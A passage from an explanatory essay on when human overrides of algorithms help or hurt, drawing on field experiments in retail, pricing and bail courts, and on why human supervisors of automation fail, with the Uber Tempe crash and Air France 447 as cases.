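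Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. In half of all decisions the standard rule is right, and in the other half an override would gain an average of ten extra weeks in stable housing. Saving the override is then worth five weeks on average, so she should use it now only for a gain of five weeks or more. If all the gains doubled, the value of waiting would double too, so she should override just as often. How often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed. If a few cases are far more serious than the rest, such as a family in immediate danger, she should save her overrides for them, but she has less reason to wait if most gains are similar.

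Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, where they had to infer the standard rule from past decisions. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of housing when it had recent vacancies, which is sensible. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing or the timing of arrivals might explain this, but it could also mean that households with the same needs had different chances because they applied on different days.

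In the model, the caseworker knows how much each household would gain, so her overrides never do harm. A real caseworker may misjudge the gain or favour one kind of family. A limit on overrides would then prevent some bad decisions as well as some good ones. To set the limit sensibly, an agency needs to check what happened to the households on both sides of each exception.

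## What happens when people may override an algorithm

Researchers have measured the effects of overrides at three companies and in one city's bail court. On average, the overrides made results worse or made no clear difference, but some helped a great deal.

People who override an algorithm can use information it lacks, but their mood and personal impressions can also affect the decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, gives courtroom examples of both. A judge may notice a gang tattoo or signs of remorse that nobody has recorded. But tiredness or the defendant's manner may also sway her, and she may feel equally sure of her decision either way.

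### When one fact should defeat a prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Even if the formula is excellent, nobody sensible would stick to it.

A little arithmetic shows why this fact wins and most others don't. A new fact changes the odds like this:

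*odds after* = *odds before* × *P*(fact | he goes out) / *P*(fact | he stays in)

A 90 percent chance that the professor will go out means odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 500 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out, learning that the professor has one lowers the odds to 9 to 500, a chance of less than 2 percent. If a colleague notices only that the professor looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay in, the odds fall to 9 to 2, or 82 percent, and the formula's prediction should stand. A fact has to be more than nine times as common among people who stay in to make staying in the more likely outcome.

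People go wrong when they override a formula for a weak reason, such as the professor being tired, as if it were as decisive as a broken leg. They also count facts twice. If the formula already includes the professor's age, his being 70 is no reason to adjust its prediction. Meehl thought formulas usually predicted better than clinicians, and he didn't offer the broken-leg example as a reason to overrule formulas often.

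### New products at a car-parts retailer

An American retailer of replacement car parts used software to flag poorly performing products for removal from its stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The company wanted to know whether the buyers were being stubborn or had information the software lacked.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested how buyers' overrides of an algorithm affected a retailer's profits. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The stores where the overrides were ignored show what would have happened without them.

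The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised it by more than 23 percent for products in their growth stage, when they are still new to the market. But most car parts are mature or in decline, and the overrides lowered profitability for those products taken together.

Past sales are little help in judging a new part, partly because of chance. Stores in this business sell their stock only about once a year. If a store sells an average of one unit of a part per year, and customers arrive at random, there is a 78 percent chance that it will sell none in the first three months. At that point, a part that will eventually sell often has the same sales record as one that never will.

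Software can reduce the role of chance by pooling sales from hundreds of stores, but sales at all of them can mislead for the same reason. While a car is under warranty, a dealership repairs it with parts bought directly from the manufacturer, so until the warranties run out, an independent retailer may sell very few of a part that fails often. In the meantime, a buyer can ask the manufacturer which parts the dealers keep ordering.

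Kesavan and Kushwaha learned about these conversations from interviews. Their experiment found that overrides helped with new products. It didn't compare buyers who had talked to suppliers with those who hadn't, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The overrides consisted of refusing to drop a product, which is a narrower skill than choosing what to stock.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short summary of research at a large retailer, reports similar findings but gives no figures. Managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, and made them worse when other people in the business pressed them for a particular answer.

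### Defendants who were never released

A bail judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law there gave judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested on a new charge.

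An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode it in 54 percent of those cases and in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release.

A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 80 the algorithm ranked safest.

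But she would have detained some of those 80, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if she had released them. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from zero to 98 percent, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have behaved well.

They narrowed this down by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges roughly at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of people, but some released far more than others. For defendants whose risk scores fell below a certain cutoff, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against the share that judge released. They then drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. Repeating this for other cutoffs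 gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

By this estimate, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues reported the same shares in the version they published in 2025.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90 percent estimate is more reliable. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

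The judges did worse than a fairly weak kind of tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools which found that their scores separated people only moderately well. Given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, such a tool would score the first higher between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Angelova and colleagues tested a more sophisticated algorithm, which did better than 95 percent of the judges.

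A judge might also override an algorithm because she has an aim other than accurate prediction. That reason is a weak defence of overrides in this court, where the law allowed only one aim and the result was similar when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society. It is a stronger defence in sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Virginia in which judges were lenient to young defendants with high risk scores. The judges may have thought that these defendants deserved mercy because they were young, even if their youth also predicted reoffending.

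### What the better judges did differently

The better judges were no more experienced than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for people with similar records. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

To test whether private information explained the difference between the two groups of judges, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated how each group used the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were adding something useful to the recorded facts, while the weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs.

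In the data, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a particularly good sign of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings that mattered, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant was a threat to others. In a survey described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they placed more importance on demographic factors, including race, while the better judges placed more on drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

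Weaker judges also let a vivid case influence their decisions about other defendants, though it revealed almost nothing about them. After a weaker judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

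These comparisons are less certain than the 90 percent figure. The "better" group consists of every judge except those the researchers were at least 90 percent sure were worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who were worse. It is also mostly unclear what the better judges knew. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the parts of the report that the researchers could code explained hardly any of the better group's advantage.

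Recommendations also affect how willing judges are to use their own judgement. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can more easily defend having followed the advice than having rejected it.

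### Keeping the good overrides and blocking the bad ones

The online fashion retailer Zalando tried sorting overrides by their likely quality. Its pricing algorithm sets a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers, who each follow one part of the market, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can increase the discount. Their discount then applies in every country, even where customers would have paid more.

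*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of the managers' discounts at random. Forecasting software had first ranked the discounts by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and included only discounts in the bottom half of the ranking. The second covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and included all discounts. The table shows the effect of blocking, so a fall in profit means the managers had been helping.

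| Discounts blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237 percent gain is misleading. Some products in that experiment lost money at the managers' prices while others made a profit, so the total was small and even a modest improvement would be a large percentage of it. In the second experiment, blocking the lower-ranked discounts raised profit by only 11 percent, which may have been luck. The 32 percent loss from blocking the higher-ranked discounts is better evidence, and it shows that some of the managers' decisions were valuable.

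Software could recognise a good human price that the pricing algorithm had not chosen. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm missed such prices because Zalando limits it, for instance by capping how far a price can move in a week. Managers can exceed those limits. If this explanation is right, some of the managers' advantage came from having more freedom than the algorithm, not from knowing more about fashion, and Zalando could get part of the same benefit by loosening the limits. The experiment did not separate the effect of freedom from that of knowledge.

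Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. A manager who cuts the price of unsold boots in February may lose margin that week but keep the company from selling them for almost nothing in April.

### A copy of the salesperson

An American aluminium retailer had no price list, so its 17 salespeople worked out a price for each order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a statistical model of each salesperson's pricing. They used 16 months of quotes to estimate how much each salesperson's profit margin depended on factors such as the metal's weight and cost and the client's past orders. Each model then applied these estimates to new orders. The models had no data on which quotes clients had accepted, so they could make a salesperson's pricing more consistent but couldn't learn a better way to price.

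For eight working days, salespeople entered a price as usual and then got an email. For 58 percent of quotes, chosen at random, the email showed the copy's price, and the salesperson could accept it, keep her own or choose another. For the remaining quotes, the email showed only her own price, as a control, because being asked to look again might be enough to make her change it.

Profit averaged $105.11 per item quoted when salespeople saw the copy's price and $94.16 when they didn't, a gain of about 11 percent. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, the later published version, reports the same figure. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes. Salespeople who saw the copy's price moved towards it only 19 percent of the time, and those who didn't see it moved in the same direction 14 percent of the time, so the gain is surprisingly large. The data cover just eight days,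 and the true effect could well be smaller.

A model that copies a salesperson's pricing can do better than she does because it leaves out her moods. The salespeople cut their margins after a day when many clients had accepted their quotes, although those successes had no bearing on what the next day's clients would pay. They also gave less weight to the model's recommendations after a good day, which looks like overconfidence. But the model also leaves out information that only the salesperson has. If a client mentions on the phone that an order is urgent, she can charge more, but the model can't take that into account.

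Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer call these broken-leg cases, after Meehl, and the experiment gives weak evidence that they exist. When salespeople saw the copy's price and moved their own in the opposite direction, clients accepted between 52 and 60 percent of the quotes. When salespeople made the same kinds of change without seeing the copy's price, clients accepted between 26 and 43 percent. Perhaps only salespeople with a good reason were willing to go against the advice. But they did so in only about 100 cases, and they chose those cases themselves.

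The rest of the evidence for human pricing comes from a simulation based on two years of quotes and a model of how clients respond to price. Letting automated copies of the salespeople price everything raised expected profit by 4.9 percent. Sending 68 percent of quotes to the copies and the rest to the salespeople raised it by 7.8 percent. The salespeople did better on orders with many items and on orders that were unusually light, heavy, cheap or expensive. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation on the same subject, adds unfamiliar clients to the list.

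A cruder rule worked almost as well. The simulation used the copy's price unless the salesperson's was far from it, in which case it used hers, and this raised expected profit by 6.7 percent. Small departures from the copy's price were apparently mostly noise, while a large one suggested that she had information the copy lacked.

The company's chief executive had rated most of the salespeople for expertise. Copying helped the less expert ones more, adding about $15 a quote compared with $5 for the experts. Handing the difficult quotes back to a person then added another $9 for the experts but only $3 for the others.

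### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In a test of identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

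Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's. If the same pattern still holds, human overrides should now do harm in more tasks, because AI outperforms people more often.

Studies published in 2026 don't settle this, because they too concern older systems. Lee and colleagues ran their experiment at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions season. They built two equally accurate models that often disagreed about the same applicant, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. A higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chances. The officers made the final decisions and mostly relied on their own judgment, but nobody can tell whether they were right to, because there is no agreed correct answer in admissions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most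 modest effects on judges' decisions. Most of the tools they reviewed are simple statistical formulas.

It is therefore unclear whether overrides help or hurt with the models of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes for a person to correct, but they don't automatically have access to what a supplier told a buyer over a drink. Some private information, though, is private only because older software couldn't use it. If somebody records the call in which a client says an order is urgent, a current model can read the transcript.

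### When overrides have helped

The four conditions that seem to matter most have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Condition | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The person has relevant facts that the algorithm lacks | The better bail judges did better than an imitation based on recorded facts | What those facts were, and that car-parts buyers got theirs from suppliers |
| The case is unfamiliar | Overrides raised profit on growth-stage car parts | That people price unusual aluminium orders better, which comes from a simulation |
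| The person gets feedback on past decisions | Not tested in any of these experiments | That feedback would make overrides better |
| Someone selects who may override, or which overrides to keep | Zalando lost profit when it blocked the higher-ranked discounts | That allowing only the better judges to override would reduce misconduct |

The main reason to think feedback would help is that these people had so little of it. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and when somebody she released is arrested again, the case usually goes to another judge. This may be why experience made no difference to the judges' performance. A car-parts buyer who keeps a product on the shelf doesn't see what its replacement would have earned. The aluminium salespeople did see a better price many times a day, but by the end of the eight days their own first prices were no closer to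 it. They may have needed more time, or to see the profits as well as the prices.

Overrides can also deprive the algorithm of feedback. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises research showing that managers' price changes alter the sales data a pricing algorithm learns from. If a manager always marks down slow-selling shoes in their second week, the algorithm gets no data on whether they would have sold at full price in the third week.

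Selecting the right people to override an algorithm takes a lot of data. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but the average judge released only about 500 defendants over more than three years. With a misconduct rate of around 15 percent, chance alone could move a judge's result by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. A court would need many years of records to be confident about a particular judge. Zalando could sort individual overrides rather than people because its managers make a great many of them and the sales figures arrive within days.

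## Why a person left to watch a machine often fails

The managers at Zalando overrode its pricing algorithm so often that they stayed in practice. Under supervisory control, by contrast, a person may watch a machine for months before having to step in, and may then have only seconds to act.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. It starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to eliminate him. The designer automates every task he knows how to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, whether or not a person would do them well. The operator also has to cope with the designer's mistakes.

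The operator usually has two jobs left: checking that the machine is working and taking over when it isn't. People can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The company also expects the operator to judge whether a computer is doing the job properly, though it installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them.

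Taking over is harder than monitoring. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Yet he takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. If the process swings about after he steps in, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. He also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

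Two other things make the problem worse over time. A good control system compensates for a developing fault, which can hide the fault until the system can no longer compensate. And the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors won't get that practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

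Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements. Strauch's later tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, cites an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. Bainbridge also recognised a limit to the argument. If a machine can simply shut itself down with little harm, as a lift can but an aircraft in the air can't, nobody has to take over in a hurry.

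### Vigilance when faults are rare

Bainbridge's claim about attention rests on experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours, and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half-hour. Bainbridge calls effective watching beyond half an hour "impossible", which overstates this result, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But watching a machine may be harder than Mackworth's task, because his jumps came many times an hour and a machine may fail only once a year.

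People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even in a short task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

A reliable machine has the same effect on the person supervising it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers do two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulator while a computer monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose computer was equally reliable throughout caught about 33 percent of its failures, while those whose computer kept changing in reliability caught about 82 percent. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well, so much of the trouble came from having other work to do. The volunteers with other work sensibly gave their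 attention to whatever seemed to need it.

This doesn't mean that a less reliable machine would be safer. When faults are rarer, the person is more likely to miss each one, but fewer get through in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, a searcher would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and the miss rate was 7 percent, but only three if ten were present and the miss rate was 30 percent, which is over four times as high.

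### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It differs from a lapse of vigilance because the person may be alert and looking at the right screen.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested how well students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were accurate, and half the students also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers had warned these students that the computer was not perfect. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

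Relying on a machine that is usually right can be reasonable, since checking everything would cancel the time it saves. The students' mistake was to use the computer in place of the gauges, which effectively left them with one source of information instead of two. The Qantas captain avoided this mistake in 2008 when he distrusted his display.

### Loss of skill

Evidence that skill fades in ordinary work is harder to get, because researchers seldom measure people's performance before automation is introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes such measurements, from four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on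 for some days and off for others.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

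The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, notes that examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for 37 percent of the examinations. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

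One of the study's figures supports the sceptics. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they had found earlier without it. In previous trials, such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

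Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, which they use to rule out other trends over time. The same argument gives reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. They may have been looking less carefully because they had got used to help, which is closer to a loss of vigilance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

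### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

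| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her previous movements at each change |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane |
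| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | That is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the car starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

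She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That seems too generous, given that she started the programme before reaching the public road, but the car's reliability probably made this feel safe. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

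Uber had made her job harder in several ways. Its engineers suppressed hard braking for a second because the software often raised false alarms, and they counted on the operator to act in the meantime. But the car didn't alert her when that second began. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the event and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

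About five months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one, who did both jobs. Supervisors could have checked the camera footage but rarely did. They still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests the problem went beyond one person.

### Air France 447

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who wasn't looking, the crew of Air France flight 447 noticed at once that something was wrong, but they could not work out what. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the problem began, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012, after searchers had recovered the recorders from the Atlantic.

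At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed sensors. The co-pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up far too sharply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. One of the speed displays was correct again after 31 seconds, but the aircraft was climbing and slowing. After 46 seconds a voice began repeating "stall", the warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The co-pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose.

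The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first fault, and everyone on board died.

The crew should have held the aircraft steady, recognised that the speed readings were unreliable and followed the procedure for that. When the stall warning sounded, they should have lowered the nose. The emergency required very little flying at first, because in its degraded mode the aircraft would have stayed nearly level with only small corrections, mostly to stop it from rolling.

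The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but did not display a message about them. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not their cause. It displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear flying too fast. Guidance bars vanished and reappeared on his display, at times indicating that he should raise the nose.

The stall warning was the worst of these problems. The system treated readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

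The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in simulator exercises where they expected them. They had not practised flying an airliner by hand at cruising height, where small control movements have large effects. The captain returned to a cockpit full of alarms without having seen how the trouble started, much as Bainbridge's operator comes to a process he hasn't been following.

The design does not excuse everything the crew did. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. Other crews had also lost their speed readings in the cruise. Most of those who heard a stall warning dismissed it, and none applied the emergency manoeuvre, but they did not pull the nose up as this pilot did, and they landed safely. The design made a brief sensor fault hard to handle, though most crews had managed it without fully understanding it.

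Woods and Sarter described this kind of failure a decade earlier in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). They found that crews are most likely to be surprised when the machine acts without a direct instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how the machine works, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing. They also argued that pilots' expertise usually makes up for these defects, so a poor design can go years without a crash. After a crash, the clues the crew missed look obvious to anyone who knows the outcome.

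### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system and its makers. Air France 447 is one of her examples.

The prosecutions after the Tempe crash followed this pattern. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

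Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea. She had a working brake and a clear view, and she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But she had no say in whether the car would brake for itself, whether a second person sat beside her, or whether anybody checked the camera. The people who made those decisions had months to think about them. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, which is a fairer account than the criminal cases produced.

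People tend to blame the operator because, like the driver in the American crash statistics, the operator is the last person who could have acted. In Tempe, her failure was also on film. A design decision, by contrast, involves many people over many meetings, and each step may have looked reasonable. Even when punishing the operator is justified, it can leave the next one with the same impossible job.

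### A human in the loop

Many companies and officials respond to worries about automation by promising to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person will supervise the machine or approve what it does. But to prevent harm, that person also needs to notice the problem, understand it, know what to do, and have the time and authority to do it. Michigan's benefits staff were in the loop, but they had little time to act on some fraud cases because the software closed them seconds after staff had opened them.

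Safety calculations can badly underestimate risk if they treat the person as an independent backup. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 trips and an alert supervisor misses one error in 100. If the supervisor stayed that alert, an error would get through once in 100,000 trips. But if supervising such a reliable machine leads people to miss half its errors, one gets through every 2,000 trips, 50 times as often.

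A human in the loop can even reduce safety if engineers remove other protections because they rely on that person. When Uber suppressed braking, it relied on the operator to act within a second, without an alert. Bainbridge had ruled out such an arrangement in 1983. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

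### Testing the remedies

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB approved of the changes but had no figures for how much they improved operators' attention.

In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 14 ordinary drivers used a Tesla for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with its partial automation switched on. They received about 3,900 reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Reminders that escalated to stronger warnings became 64 percent less frequent after the first week. The drivers had learned to respond, but the researchers thought that some had also learned to fit other activities around the reminders.

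Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly, but then failed to avoid an obstacle in plain view. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

Regular practice seems to help manual skill. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, generally flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, even when they had far more experience. The pilots hadn't been assigned to their routes at random, but recent practice is the most likely explanation.

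In an emergency, a crew needs more than accurate hand-flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a jumbo-jet simulator and found their hand-flying rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A few minutes of hand-flying on a clear day does not practise these skills. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the software did cause the decline, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

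Simulators can expose crews to failures they rarely meet in normal work, but crews often know what is coming. The BEA criticised this in Air France's training. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tried a remedy with 20 airline pilots. Half practised failures in a predictable order. The other half, who practised varied and unpredictable failures, did better in a later surprise test. The groups were small, and the researchers did not follow the pilots long enough to see whether the benefit lasted.

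Inserting test faults makes problems less rare, which is meant to keep people alert. Airports already do this by adding pictures of weapons to some X-ray images and telling the screener afterwards that they were fake. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback on each answer. The bursts worked largely by making people more willing to report a target, so false alarms also increased. That may be acceptable for luggage, which staff can search again, but a driver who brakes hard for nothing may cause a crash.

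Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. A test fault must therefore be one the person can recognise as a test afterwards, and it can't put anyone in danger. Fake images easily meet both conditions, unlike a fake pedestrian on a real road.

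Training people to understand a machine's weaknesses has had limited success against automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors a chatbot's advice on six written cases. All the doctors had already had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases, and they scored about 14 percentage points lower in diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The training may have prevented some mistakes, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

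## How to divide work between people and machines

Training, cameras and planted faults can all make a person a better supervisor, but a designer can also give that person a different job. Fitts's list doesn't help much with this because it sorts abilities, and most tasks require several abilities in turn.

### Four stages of a task

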